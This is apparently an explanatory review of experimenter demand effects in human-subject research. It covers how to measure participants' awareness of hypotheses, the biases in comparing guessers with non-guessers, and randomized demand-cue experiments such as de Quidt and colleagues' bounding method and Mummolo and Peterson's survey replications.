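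A forced-choice rate therefore needs a baseline, and the obvious one is chance. Suppose a list has four options and 55% of participants choose correctly. If those who don't know the answer pick at random, a quarter of them will be right by luck. The share who know the answer is then 40%, because lucky guesses among the other 60% add 15 percentage points.

But people who don't know the answer rarely pick at random. If the researchers show the same list to people who haven't taken part and 50% of them choose correctly from common sense, only 10% of participants need to have learned the hypothesis from the study for 55% to answer correctly, because half of the other 90% would have chosen correctly anyway.

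The same issue arises when researchers tell some participants what the hypothesis is, as in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, because some of the participants who aren't told will also pick the correct hypothesis.

The corrected figure of 10% can also be too low. A participant may have guessed the hypothesis from common sense while she was still listening to the music, so her belief could have affected her answers even though it didn't come from the researcher's cues. An open question before the list would help to identify such people.

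### Why participants may not admit to knowing

Corneille and Lush point out that researchers who question participants afterwards assume that people can observe their own thoughts accurately and put them into words, and that they are willing to share them. The last assumption failed in a study by Nichols and Maner, *The good-subject effect* (2008). Before the study began, a confederate (somebody secretly working with the researchers) told 100 participants what its hypothesis supposedly was. According to Corneille and Lush, none of them admitted in the interview afterwards that they had known it. They probably hadn't forgotten it, since they tended to behave in ways that confirmed it.

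These interviews do sometimes work. In the delay-discounting study, 23 people volunteered predictions that the researchers really held. Nichols and Maner's participants had heard the hypothesis from someone else, and may have felt that they weren't supposed to know it or that they would get the other person into trouble. A student who works out the hypothesis herself has less to hide and may even be proud of it. But Nichols and Maner's interview missed everyone in a group that the researchers knew had heard the hypothesis, so a report that "no participant guessed the hypothesis" deserves little weight on its own.

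Orne warned in 1962 that a researcher may struggle to get a valid report because the participant "as well as he himself has considerable interest in appearing naive". A participant may expect that if she admits she knew the hypothesis, the researcher will throw away her data, and she will have wasted an hour without helping science. This matters most to good subjects, so the people a researcher most needs to identify may be the most likely to hide what they knew.

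Researchers also have reasons not to press participants about whether they guessed the hypothesis. They may have to exclude anyone who admits to knowing it, and if many do, the study may be unpublishable. A researcher can satisfy a reviewer by asking one vague question and reporting that nobody guessed. Currie and his colleagues rated the answers blind, which reduces bias in the coding but can't detect guesses that participants didn't write down.

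Some under-reporting probably happens just because participants want to leave. The question usually comes last, and "no idea" is the quickest answer. Some of the 23 people who wrote this in the fruit study may have had an idea but not bothered to type it, particularly since they were online and nobody was waiting for a reply.

### Why participants may seem to know more than they did

Questions can also create the awareness they are supposed to measure. Somebody who never thought about the robot's sound will start thinking about it when a researcher asks which feature of the sound changed. Corneille and Lush describe a trade-off in which vague questions may miss what participants knew and precise ones may inform them of a hypothesis they hadn't considered. They add that participants may claim an understanding they didn't have during the study, or may claim ignorance because they think this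 is what the researcher wants to hear.

Participants may also work out the hypothesis from what they have just done, as Orne suspected in his early hypnosis research. A student in the delay-discounting experiment might notice that she chose to wait for the money whenever she thought about a holiday, and conclude that the experiment was testing this effect. She would state the hypothesis correctly afterwards, but her guess couldn't have influenced the choices that led to it.

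It is unclear how often this happens. It didn't seem to help with Lambdin and Shaffer's lottery problem. When they gave the problem to another group of students, 96% chose the better lottery in the plain version and only 33% in the disguised version. Most of the students who had to guess the hypothesis presumably switched in the same way, yet only 3% identified it. They may not have noticed their inconsistency, because the problem hides the fact that the two versions are the same. People are more likely to notice that they have been unusually patient with money.

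One remedy is to ask participants when they had the idea. In *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, a study of how people learn to fear a signal, the researchers asked 16 participants to write down the goal of the study, and then to say whether they had considered this goal during the experiment and whether they thought it had affected their responses. This is better than only asking for a guess, but it relies on memory, and a hypothesis that seems obvious at the end of a study can easily feel as if it was obvious from the start.

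Orne's alternative was to question people who never take part in the experiment. In his "pre-experimental inquiry", the researcher takes them through the procedure and asks them to imagine how they would respond. They can't infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour, and they have no data to protect by pretending not to know it. But they can give the study their full attention, while real participants have to watch the robot or choose between sums of money. Their answers show what an attentive person could learn from the cues, which may be a good deal more than the participants learned.

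## Comparisons of participants who guessed with those who did not

Researchers can ask participants what they thought a study was testing, then compare those who guessed correctly with those who didn't. Some psychologists have found very large differences between the two groups' results. If only the guessers show the predicted effect, they may have produced it on purpose, but the groups may also differ for other reasons.

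### Pleasant and unpleasant syllables

The largest difference comes from a dispute about evaluative conditioning. In the late 1950s, Staats and Staats reported that people come to like a nonsense syllable if they repeatedly hear pleasant words just after seeing it, even when they don't notice the connection. Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, repeated their procedure with 288 psychology students at the University of Nebraska.

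Page told the students that he was studying how well people learn two lists at once. Syllables appeared on a screen, and after each one the experimenter said a word, which the students repeated in unison. For half of the groups, "yof" always came with pleasant words and "wuh" with unpleasant ones, and for the other half it was the reverse. The remaining syllables came with neutral words. The students then rated how pleasant each syllable was, and Page used the difference between the ratings of "yof" and "wuh" as a score between −6 and +6. A positive score meant that a student preferred the syllable that came with pleasant words.

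Page then used a long questionnaire to separate two kinds of awareness. Some students had noticed which syllables were paired with which kind of word. Most of these students had also realised, before rating the syllables, what ratings the experimenter expected.

| What students said they had known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither the pairings nor the expected ratings | −0.02 |
| The pairings only | 0.11 |
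| The pairings and the expected ratings | 4.6 |

More than half of the students who knew the expected ratings and cooperated had the highest possible score, compared with two of the 195 who didn't know them. Most of the cooperating students with lower scores had noticed just one of the two pairings, so they gave one syllable an extreme rating and the other an ordinary one. The seven students who said they had resisted showed no conditioning.

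Page concluded that the conditioned attitudes were entirely an artifact of demand characteristics. In interviews for an earlier study, one woman had told him that she didn't really dislike the name Bill, which was her husband's, but had marked it as bad for the purposes of the experiment.

Page suggests that some other students took the rating scales to be a test of whether they had spotted the pattern. His questionnaire encouraged this reading by asking students to place themselves on a scale from "Resist the influence" to "Mark the right answers". A student who thinks she is taking a quiz wants to get it right. She knows which response the experimenter expects, but she is wrong about the hypothesis and may not care whether it turns out to be true. So Page's results are better evidence that people give the response they think is expected than that they try to confirm hypotheses.

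Staats also objected, according to Zanna (1970), that questionnaires like Page's may produce awareness as well as measure it. A student might also have worked out the expected ratings from the ones she had just given, much as Orne suspected in his hypnosis study.

Page anticipated this problem and asked students when they had noticed the pairings and whether they had thought about the expected ratings before giving their own. This helps, but the students had to answer from memory. The judges who coded the questionnaires also read each student's account of how she decided on her ratings, so their coding wasn't independent of her behaviour. The same problem affects the result for the 18 students who knew only the pairings. Someone who noticed the pairings but gave both syllables neutral ratings has little reason to say afterwards that the experimenter expected extreme ones. These students'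 average of 0.11 is weak evidence that noticing the pairings has no effect on its own. Insko and Oakes measured both kinds of awareness and found that knowing the expected ratings had no additional effect.

Page also varied two things experimentally, so these results don't depend on what students remembered. Adding neutral syllables made the pairings harder to notice, and the average score fell from 1.77 with two extra syllables to 0.66 with ten, although the number of pairings stayed the same. This counts against conditioning without awareness, but it fits both Page's view and Insko and Oakes's. Page also randomly divided class lists so that half of the students took part at the start of the semester and half 11 weeks later. The later students, who had studied psychology for most of a semester, averaged 1.80, and the earlier ones 0.94. This difference is harder to explain as conditioning.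 It would be expected if a psychology course makes people better at working out what psychologists want, though the course might also make them pay closer attention.

### Guns on the table

Page and Scheidt made a similar argument about the "weapons effect" in 1971. Berkowitz and LePage (1967), in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, had claimed that just seeing a weapon can make people more aggressive. Their participants could give electric shocks to someone who had supposedly shocked them, in some cases with guns lying nearby. According to Corneille and Lush, Page and Scheidt generally failed to reproduce the effect but did find it in participants who were aware of the hypothesis and seemed willing to go along with it. They added that the experiments with the most blatant cues may be the most likely to produce publishable results.

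Leonard Berkowitz replied the same year in an article whose title refers to "the myth of the compliant subject". Compliance would be odd here because a participant has to give somebody more shocks to confirm the hypothesis. That is unlikely to make her look good, and participants in Sigall's experiment put looking good ahead of helping the experimenter. If participants in the weapons study had the same priorities, those who saw through it should have given fewer shocks. But a participant who has seen through the study may also suspect that nobody is really getting the shocks, in which case she has little reason not to press the button.

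The weapons result may also be due to chance. When an effect doesn't appear in a whole sample, a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will probably find it in one of them by luck. With four separate subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The result would be more convincing if another team had predicted in advance that only aware and willing participants would show the effect, and then found this.

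### Backpacks and hills

Frank Durgin and his colleagues had an advantage over Page because they varied what participants believed as well as asking about it. They tested the theory that people see a hill as steeper when climbing it would take more effort. In a famous 1999 study, Bhalla and Proffitt had found that people wearing heavy backpacks gave higher estimates of slope.

This hypothesis is easy to guess. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort* (2008), researchers described a similar experiment, about judging distances while wearing a backpack, to 14 students. Nine stated the hypothesis correctly, including the direction of the effect, and the other five predicted an effect without specifying its direction.

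Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, had participants judge how steep a slope was while wearing a heavy backpack. The researchers told some participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscles' electrical activity. Those who believed this gave the same estimates as people with no backpack. The highest estimates came from undeceived participants who guessed that the backpack was supposed to affect their judgment and also said that it had.

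Guessing the purpose may not be enough to change behavior. *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant*, a later paper on slope judgments, recounts that most people who wore a backpack in these experiments assumed it was meant to affect their estimates. Only a subset indicated that they had cooperated, and this subset gave reliably higher estimates. If that is right, a simple split between guessers and non-guessers would put participants who cooperated in the same group as those who guessed but did not cooperate.

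It is less clear what participants meant when they said the backpack had affected them. Durgin (2017), in *Counterpoint*, treats this as an implicit admission of cooperation, since they had seen the slope only while wearing the backpack and so couldn't know whether it looked steeper than usual. But a participant who has guessed the hypothesis and remembers giving a high number may still sincerely believe that the backpack was responsible.

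The cover story is better evidence, because it changed what participants believed before they gave their estimates. Simone Schnall suggested instead that people's explanations for their own effort affect how they see the hill. If so, a cover story that draws attention to the backpack could remove a real effect on perception. Durgin replied that people normally wear backpacks to carry things, so carrying equipment is closer to everyday life than Bhalla and Proffitt's procedure, in which participants put on a backpack to estimate its weight and then kept it on. This seems a good reply, at least to the charge that the cover story made the situation artificial. In *The Social Psychology Of Perception Experiments*, Durgin, Klein and colleagues (2012) later used a real hill and assessed demand in three ways. They concluded that the requirement to wear a backpack may still be the main cause of the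 higher estimates.

In another experiment, some participants guessed the hypothesis but were mistaken about which condition they were in. As Durgin describes it, participants arrived without having eaten and drank something that contained either sugar or an artificial sweetener. Most of those who got the sweetener assumed it was sugar. The researchers told participants that they had to wait ten minutes for the drink's "electrolytes" to be absorbed, but about a quarter still suspected that the sugar was supposed to affect how steep the hill looked.

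According to the effort theory, people who are short of sugar should see a hill as steeper. But the participants who had drunk sweetener and suspected the hypothesis gave lower estimates of the slope than everyone else. They thought they had drunk sugar, and their answers matched what the theory predicts for people who had. An ordinary comparison of guessers with non-guessers can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of beliefs about it, but here the two effects should have moved the estimates in opposite directions.

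However, suspicious participants who had drunk sugar did not lower their estimates. They held the same beliefs as the suspicious participants who had not drunk it, so beliefs alone can't explain the difference. Durgin thinks that low blood sugar makes people more likely to cooperate with the experimenter. He had proposed this before, but his explanation now depends on a second claim that needs its own evidence.

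### When few participants guess

In Page's experiment the aware students were numerous and shifted their ratings a long way. In many studies only a small minority guess the hypothesis, and their effect on the average is then small. If a share *a* of the sample is aware and awareness shifts their responses by δ on average, the group average moves by

*a* × δ.

Page's numbers fit this closely. The 86 students who knew the expected ratings and cooperated were 30% of the sample, and they can account for the entire effect. If they averaged 4.6 and everybody else averaged zero, the whole sample would average 0.30 × 4.6, or about 1.4. Page reports an average of 1.37.

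In a more typical case, 15% of participants might be aware of the hypothesis, and their responses might shift by half an SD. The average across all participants would then move by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 SD. A researcher would need about 2,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

In the delay-discounting study, 12 of 82 participants named the predicted effect of thinking about the future. At most 15% of the sample can have both named the effect and shown it, so it would be hard to attribute the whole result to people who stated the hypothesis. But we can't tell from this figure whether guessing made a difference. Suppose that 10 of the 12 guessers became more patient. They would be 12% of the sample regardless of how the other 70 participants behaved. If 58 of those 70 also became more patient, guessers and non-guessers were equally likely to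 show the effect. If only 14 did, guessers were about four times as likely to show it.

Duff and colleagues also had 11 participants who guessed wrong predictions, such as that remembering past events would make people more patient. The lack of a significant effect of past events doesn't show that these people ignored their guesses. Even if all 11 had shifted by half an SD, the average would have moved by only 0.07 SD, which is far too little to detect in a sample of 82.

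For the robot experiments, the low rate of guessing is more informative. Every participant heard both versions of the sound, so the effect size is the average shift between the two divided by the SD of people's shifts. This puts a limit on what a minority can do. If a share *a* shifts by δ and nobody else shifts at all, the average shift is *a*δ and the SD of the shifts is δ√(*a*(1 − *a*)). Dividing one by the other gives

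√(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

Guessers who exaggerate more shift the average further, but they also make the sample more varied, so the size of the shift cancels out. If 10% of participants guess, the largest effect they can produce on their own is 0.33, however much they exaggerate. Random variation in everyone's answers would make it smaller. Currie and colleagues report effects of 0.52 or more in similar earlier experiments. Guessers would have to be at least 21% of the sample to produce an effect of 0.52 on their own.

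Both calculations cover only participants who guessed correctly. A wrong guess can also bias the average if many people share it and it pushes them in the same direction. In the sad-music study, for example, 40% of participants might believe the researcher is testing whether slow music makes people tired. If they report less energy and this lowers their mood scores by 0.3 SD, the average falls by 0.12 SD. That shift is larger than the 0.075 SD from the correct guessers, and it looks the same as support for the hypothesis.

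The formula also describes one group at a time. In a study with two groups, participants in the control group may also guess the hypothesis and shift their answers the other way. If 15% of each group guess it and shift their answers by half an SD, in opposite directions in the two groups, the difference between the groups grows by 0.15 SD.

### Attention and experience

Even if participants reported perfectly what they knew about the hypothesis, and knew it before they responded, guessers would differ from non-guessers in other ways. For example, attentive participants are more likely to notice both the cues to the hypothesis and the treatment.

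Suppose that half of the participants in the sad-music study listen carefully and the other half don't. The music lowers careful listeners' mood by 0.6 SD and the others' mood by 0.2 SD. Of the careful listeners, 40% guess the hypothesis, compared with 10% of the others. Guessing doesn't change anyone's mood or answers. Careful listeners then make up 80% of the guessers but only 40% of the non-guessers, so the average effect is 0.52 SD among guessers and 0.36 SD among non-guessers. The 0.16 SD difference comes entirely from how carefully the participants listened.

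Page could rule out that aware students simply liked to use the ends of rating scales, because they didn't give extreme ratings to the syllables that came with neutral words. But he couldn't rule out that aware and unaware students differed in how much attention they paid to the pairings, and conditioning might also require that attention. Students who knew what conditioning was were also more likely to realise how the experimenter expected them to rate the syllables.

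The bias can also hide a link. Experienced participants may be good at guessing hypotheses but respond less to the music because mood studies bore them. If they also exaggerate their sadness to help the researcher, the two differences could cancel out. Corneille and Lush mention a study by Laney and colleagues (2008) in which the participants thought to be most at risk of demand effects showed the reverse of the usual result. A researcher could measure attention and experience beforehand and adjust for them, but she would have to think of every relevant difference. She would not need to do this if she randomly assigned who learns the hypothesis.

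### Dropping the guessers

Many researchers remove the participants who guessed and check whether the effect remains, instead of comparing the two groups. Staats and Staats did this with students who said they had noticed the connection between the lists. Removing guessers can bias the result if the treatment influences who guesses.

Suppose the music lowers mood by 1 SD in half of the listeners and does nothing for the rest, so that the average effect is 0.5 SD. Of those affected, 40% notice that they feel worse and guess the hypothesis from this, and nobody else guesses it. If the researcher drops the 20 guessers from a sample of 100, only 30 of the remaining 80 listeners were affected, and the average effect falls to about 0.38 SD. Demand then appears to explain a quarter of the original effect, although it caused none of it.

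Dropping guessers can also create an effect. If the treatment contains the only clue to the hypothesis, the researcher will lose attentive people from the treatment group and hardly any from the control group. The treatment group might then do worse on a memory test because its most attentive members have gone, even if the researcher assigned everyone to groups at random.

The backpack study could have a mild form of this problem. Durgin reports that about a quarter of the participants who heard the cover story were still suspicious. Comparing only those who believed it with people who wore no backpack would exclude sceptics from only the first group. If sceptical people tend to give higher estimates anyway, this would make the cover story look more effective than it was. Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting the result for everyone assigned to each condition, alongside the result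 without the guessers.

### What a poor questionnaire hides

Questionnaires miss some people who knew the hypothesis and flag others who didn't, so each group contains people who belong in the other. This usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

In a hypothetical study, 40 of 100 participants know the hypothesis, and knowing it shifts their responses by 0.50 SD. The questionnaire correctly flags 30% of those who know and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

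| | Knew the hypothesis | Didn't know it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as aware | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 54 | 82 |

Of the 18 people flagged as aware, 12 (67%) actually knew the hypothesis, as did 28 (34%) of the 82 people not flagged. Knowing the hypothesis shifts responses by 0.50 SD, and the groups differ by 32.5 percentage points in how many people knew, so their average responses differ by about 0.325 × 0.50, or 0.16 SD. Attention produced the same difference in the earlier example, where knowing the hypothesis had no effect. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of the difference whether knowing the hypothesis affected responses.

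The researcher would probably miss the true difference of 0.50 SD anyway. For an 80% chance of detecting it, she would need about 130 participants with a perfect questionnaire and about 2,000 with this one. A study of a hundred people with one vague question at the end could therefore report that "guessers and non-guessers did not differ significantly" even if guessing were strongly linked to behaviour.

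These figures assume that the questionnaire's mistakes are unrelated to how people behaved. Nichols and Maner's participants tended to confirm the hypothesis they had heard and then all denied knowing it, which suggests that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose that 20 of the 40 people who know the hypothesis shift their responses by a full SD to help the researcher, and all 20 hide that they know it. The other 20 don't act on what they know, and the questionnaire identifies 12 of them. The people flagged as aware then show no shift, while those counted as unaware average about 0.24 SD in the predicted direction.

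## Experiments that tell participants the hypothesis

Researchers can tell some randomly chosen participants the hypothesis instead of waiting for them to guess it. They do this by adding a demand cue, a statement of what the researcher expects or wants, to the instructions. Because the cue is assigned at random, a difference in behaviour between the groups is due to the cue or to chance, not to one group being more attentive or experienced.

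Researchers can also ask all participants what they thought the hypothesis was, to measure how much the cue changed their beliefs. Without that measurement, the cue's effect on behaviour is hard to interpret. If behaviour stayed the same, participants may have known the hypothesis and ignored it, or they may have skipped the sentence that stated it.

### From a confederate to a line of text

Nichols and Maner's study is one of the clearer cases of people acting on a hypothesis they knew. A confederate told 100 participants the hypothesis, and all of them denied having heard it. They tended to respond in ways that confirmed it, and how far they did so depended on their attitude to the experimenter. That fits Orne's good subject, who is trying to help somebody. But liking the experimenter, unlike hearing the hypothesis, can't be randomly assigned, so participants with different attitudes may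 also have differed in other ways, such as how closely they listened to the confederate.

Hearing about a study from another person in the laboratory also differs from reading a sentence about it on a screen. Most later experiments used on-screen text, which let researchers recruit far more people.

The largest set of these experiments comes from economics. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested demand cues in 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people, most of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. One task was the dictator game, in which a participant divides money, here $1, between herself and a stranger who has no say.

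Some participants read a weak cue that began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will give more", meaning more than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less". A separate experiment used a strong cue, which was worded as a request and began "You will do us a favor if you give more" or "less".

With the weak cue, participants gave an average of 38 cents when told the researchers expected them to give more and 32 cents when told they expected less. With the strong cue, the averages were 43 and 25 cents. Across the 11 tasks, the gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 SD for the weak cue and was not significant in most tasks. For the strong cue, it averaged 0.6 SD and was significant in every task.

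These gaps are between groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions. If both directions work equally well, the weak cue moved people by only about 0.07 SD compared with no cue, roughly half the 0.13 SD gap. The halved figure is the one to compare with experiments that test one cue against none.

### Knowing and being asked

De Quidt and colleagues also asked participants what result they thought the researchers wanted. The weak and strong cues changed the answers by similar amounts, which suggests that the strong cue's larger effect did not come mainly from making the researchers' wishes clearer. In the dictator game, 54% of those who read the weak "more" cue said that the researchers wanted to find large gifts, compared with 23% of those who read the weak "less" cue. For the strong cues, the figures were 65% and 24%.

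The difference between beliefs and behaviour is even clearer in the trust game. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The table shows the results for second players, taken from the paper and its online appendix.

| | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| "More" group who said the researchers wanted large returns | 67% | 39% |
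| "Less" group who said this | 8% | 22% |
| Difference in belief | 59 points | 17 points |
| Difference in money returned | 0.29 SD | about 1 SD |

The strong cue changed players' stated beliefs less than a third as much as the weak cue did, but it changed the amount they returned more than three times as much. Asking for a favour therefore seems to have made players more willing to comply without making them better informed. A player can return more money because a researcher asked her to, without guessing at the hypothesis, much like the people who added up Orne's sheets of random digits.

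The model in the paper has room for this distinction. A participant chooses the action *a* that maximises

*v*(*a*) + φ × *a* × E[*h*].

The first term, *v*(*a*), is what the action is worth to her for its own sake, including the money she keeps and the pleasure of sharing. The value of *h* is 1 if the researcher wants a high action and −1 if he wants a low one. E[*h*] is her expected value of *h*, so if she thinks it 75% likely that he wants a high action, E[*h*] is 0.5. φ is how much she cares about pleasing him.

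Because the model multiplies φ by E[*h*], a demand effect requires both to be nonzero. A participant who knows what the researcher wants but doesn't care (φ = 0) acts as she would have anyway, like a faithful subject. One who wants to help but doesn't know how (E[*h*] = 0) does the same. A negativistic subject has a φ below zero. In the basic version, a cue changes only E[*h*]. The trust game suggests that asking for a favour also raises φ, an effect that de Quidt and colleagues allow for in an extension of the model.

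In another experiment, about 1,000 people on MTurk played either the dictator game or an investment game twice, first with no cue and then with a strong one. According to the appendix, 608 of 999 changed their choice in the direction requested, 344 didn't change it, and 47 changed it in the opposite direction. If people had been changing their choices at random, about as many would have moved against the request as with it. Negativistic subjects therefore seem to have been rare, at least among paid workers who received a polite request.

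Some participants who didn't change their behavior may have been unable to change it in the direction requested. In the dictator game, 44% of those asked to give less gave the same amount as before, compared with 30% of those asked to give more. Anyone who had given nothing the first time couldn't give less the second time.

But strong cues do not always have large effects. Winichakul and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of experimenter demand on inference*, used the same "do us a favor" wording in four other tasks, involving lotteries and gifts to charity. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that the effects were small and inconsistent, both online and in a laboratory. So the average of 0.6 SD may depend as much on the 11 tasks as on the wording.

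One figure in the 2017 draft of *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* relates participants' beliefs about the hypothesis to their behaviour. Among participants who reported the belief that matched their strong cue, the gap between "more" and "less" was about 1 SD, well above the average for everyone. But the figure sorts participants by what they believed, so it has the same weakness as comparing guessers with non-guessers. People who want to please a researcher, for example, may try harder to find out what he wants.

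### Putting bounds on a result

The economists mainly wanted to know whether a researcher can tell how large an effect would have been without the cues that participants picked up on their own. This matters in practice when a critic says that the effect is due to demand and nobody knows what those cues were.

They address this by deliberately pushing participants in both directions. Suppose a participant would give 35 cents if she never thought about the researcher. If she would give at least 35 cents after a "more" cue and at most 35 after a "less" cue, her natural choice lies between the two amounts. If this holds for everyone in a group, it also holds for the group's average.

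Most experiments compare two conditions, so the method has to cover a difference. Call the treatment condition 1 and the control condition 0, and write *a*₁(+) for the average in the treatment condition when participants get the "more" cue, *a*₀(−) for the average in the control condition when they get the "less" cue, and so on. The smallest difference compatible with the bounds comes from pushing the treatment group down and the control group up. The largest comes from doing the reverse. The true effect then lies between

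*a*₁(−) − *a*₀(+) and *a*₁(+) − *a*₀(−).

They applied this to a task in which participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Some earned a cent for every 100 points, while others earned nothing for their score. Without cues, the paid group scored about 541 points more than the unpaid group. A critic might object that the paid group realised the researchers hoped people would work harder for money. With the strong cue, the average scores were roughly as follows.

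| | "Do us a favor" and work less | "Do us a favor" and work more |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 1,020 | 1,620 |
| One cent per 100 points | 1,800 | 1,970 |

The lower bound is the score of paid people who were trying to slack minus the score of unpaid people who were trying to work hard, which is 1,800 − 1,620, or about 180 points. The upper bound is the score of paid people who were trying to work hard minus the score of unpaid people who were trying to slack, which is 1,970 − 1,020, or about 950 points. In SD units, de Quidt and colleagues put the effect of payment between 0.23 and 1.21. The range is wide but entirely above zero, so demand on this scale could exaggerate the effect of payment but could not account for all of it.

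With the weak cue, the bounds are much closer together, at 530 and 588 points (0.67 and 0.75 SD). The gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty from sampling error. Unpaid participants scored slightly higher when told that the researchers expected less of them, the opposite of what the cue should produce, so the economists replaced both unpaid averages with their midpoint before calculating the bounds. With sampling error included, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 410 to 702 points.

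The method assumes that the cue outweighs whatever the participant had already concluded about what the researchers want. If the study itself convinces her that they want hard work, a "less" cue that only makes her doubt this will not push her below her natural effort. No one can check this assumption directly, because no one can observe what she would have done without thinking about the researchers.

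The belief data give some reason to doubt the bounds for paid participants. Among those given no cue, 89% said that the researchers wanted to find high effort. Among those who had just read that they would do the researchers a favour by working less, 51% still said so. Perhaps they hadn't taken in the request, or perhaps they thought it was a trick and the researchers hoped they would work hard anyway. For people like these, the score of 1,800 is not a safe lower limit, and the lower bound of 180 points may be too high. In their 2017 draft, de Quidt and colleagues concluded from their belief data that the bounds hold for both kinds of cue, which seems too optimistic for the paid group.

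The researchers also used the strong cue to estimate φ. They found that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay, or a fifth of a cent per 100 points. This estimate assumes that everyone who read the strong cue was certain what the researchers wanted. If half of the paid "less" group thought the researchers wanted the opposite, the true value could be quite different.

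### Willing or able

A demand cue may change everyone's answers without affecting the result of an experiment. If participants who learn the hypothesis give five cents more in both conditions, the difference between the conditions stays the same. The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, therefore looked at whether telling people the hypothesis changed the difference itself:

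(treatment − control among those told) − (treatment − control among those not told).

They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents from MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics. In one, respondents read about a man on welfare who had either been injured at work or never bothered to get a job, and said whether the state should restrict access to welfare. In another, they said whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which was a democracy in one version but not the other. The other three concerned a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, the choice between news stories from friendly and hostile outlets, and a job applicant with a stereotypically white or Black name. The job applicant experiment found no discrimination, but the other four reproduced the original effects.

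Some respondents got only a hint about the purpose, and others were told the hypothesis explicitly. In some versions, the researchers told one group to expect an effect in one direction and another group to expect the opposite, with a short justification for each. This helps separate two motives in the news experiment, where people may choose a friendly outlet because they like it or because they think the researchers expect them to. If the researchers say they expect people to be open-minded and choose the hostile outlet, respondents who want to meet that expectation have a reason to choose it even if they prefer the friendly one.

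None of this reliably changed the results. The closest thing to an effect was in the first news experiment, where respondents who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to behave as it predicted. This did not happen again in the second news experiment.

However, the statements had a fairly small effect on what respondents knew. Without any information, 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven. An explicit statement raised this by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the first news experiment. If the statement works only through knowledge, it could have changed the behaviour of fewer than one respondent in five. Even if knowing the hypothesis increased the treatment effect among those people by 10 percentage points, the average effect would have risen by less than two points, which is easy to miss. The true change in knowledge was larger if some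 respondents understood the statement but forgot it before they saw the list. Either way, the null result is better evidence that stating the hypothesis in the instructions has little effect on a survey experiment's results than that knowing the hypothesis has little effect on a person's behaviour.

Mummolo and Peterson then tested whether respondents were unwilling or unable to confirm the hypothesis. Confirming it takes some thought, since each person sees only one version of the story and has to work out which answer would support it. The researchers told some respondents the hypothesis and promised them an extra $0.25 if their responses supported it.

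On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect of describing the nuclear state as a democracy by 14 percentage points. It increased the effect in the welfare experiment by five points, which was of borderline significance. The bonus had no detectable effect on Qualtrics, or when the researchers combined all the experiments. Qualtrics respondents were much less likely to have taken in the hypothesis, so they may not have been reading closely enough to notice that they could earn more.

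The researchers conclude that, with rare exceptions, respondents seem largely unable to produce demand effects. This is odd, because MTurk workers produced a large one for 25 cents. It seems more likely that these workers, at least, could have helped all along but saw no reason to. In the economists' model, this would mean their φ was close to zero without the payment.

The cues may have made no difference because the respondents who would act on the hypothesis had already guessed it. A third picked the right hypothesis without any help, and if they acted on it, the "uninformed" group's results were already affected. Most respondents took part in more than one experiment, so Mummolo and Peterson identified those who had guessed the hypothesis of the first and looked at how they behaved in the second. This still compares guessers with non-guessers, but the guess came before the second experiment,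 so that experiment's treatment couldn't have influenced it.

Among people who received no information, the treatment effect in the second experiment was six percentage points larger for those who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier one, with a standard error of four. The difference is not significant, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of 14 points. Guessing one hypothesis also poorly predicted guessing another, with a correlation of 0.14 or less for five of the six pairs of experiments. So many of the people counted as guessers probably didn't know the second hypothesis, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

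If we take the six points at face value, demand would have inflated the average effect from about 18 points to about 20 or 21, since guessers made up 38% of this group. To see how much such inflation would matter, Mummolo and Peterson subtracted three points from each of 40 published effects. Two lost statistical significance. Four changed sign, but none of those four had been significant before the subtraction.

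### Three experiments on Prolific

Lucas Woodley and three colleagues at Harvard planned to test a method for reducing demand effects, but could not find any to reduce (*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, 2026). They recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, a website that supplies researchers with paid participants, and admitted only those with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%. Such people have plenty of practice at working out what a study is about, and a reason to please researchers, who can reject their work. In each experiment, about 250 people got a cue in one direction, 250 got a cue in the other and 250 were in a control group. The control group got no information about the hypothesis in the first two experiments, and in the third the researchers told them to expect no effect. The researchers predicted effects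 of 0.1 to 0.3 SD before they began.

The first experiment used the dictator game and the economists' weak cue, because this was one of the few games in which that cue had clearly worked. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought the hypothesis was that people would send a large or a small share of the dollar. Among those who read the "more" cue, 57% answered "large", compared with 14% of those who read no cue and 7% of those who read the "less" cue. The amounts the three groups gave were much closer together, at 35, 32 and 31 cents respectively. Compared with no cue, the "more" cue changed giving by 0.13 SD (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.31) and the "less" cue changed it by −0.04 SD (−0.21 to 0.14).

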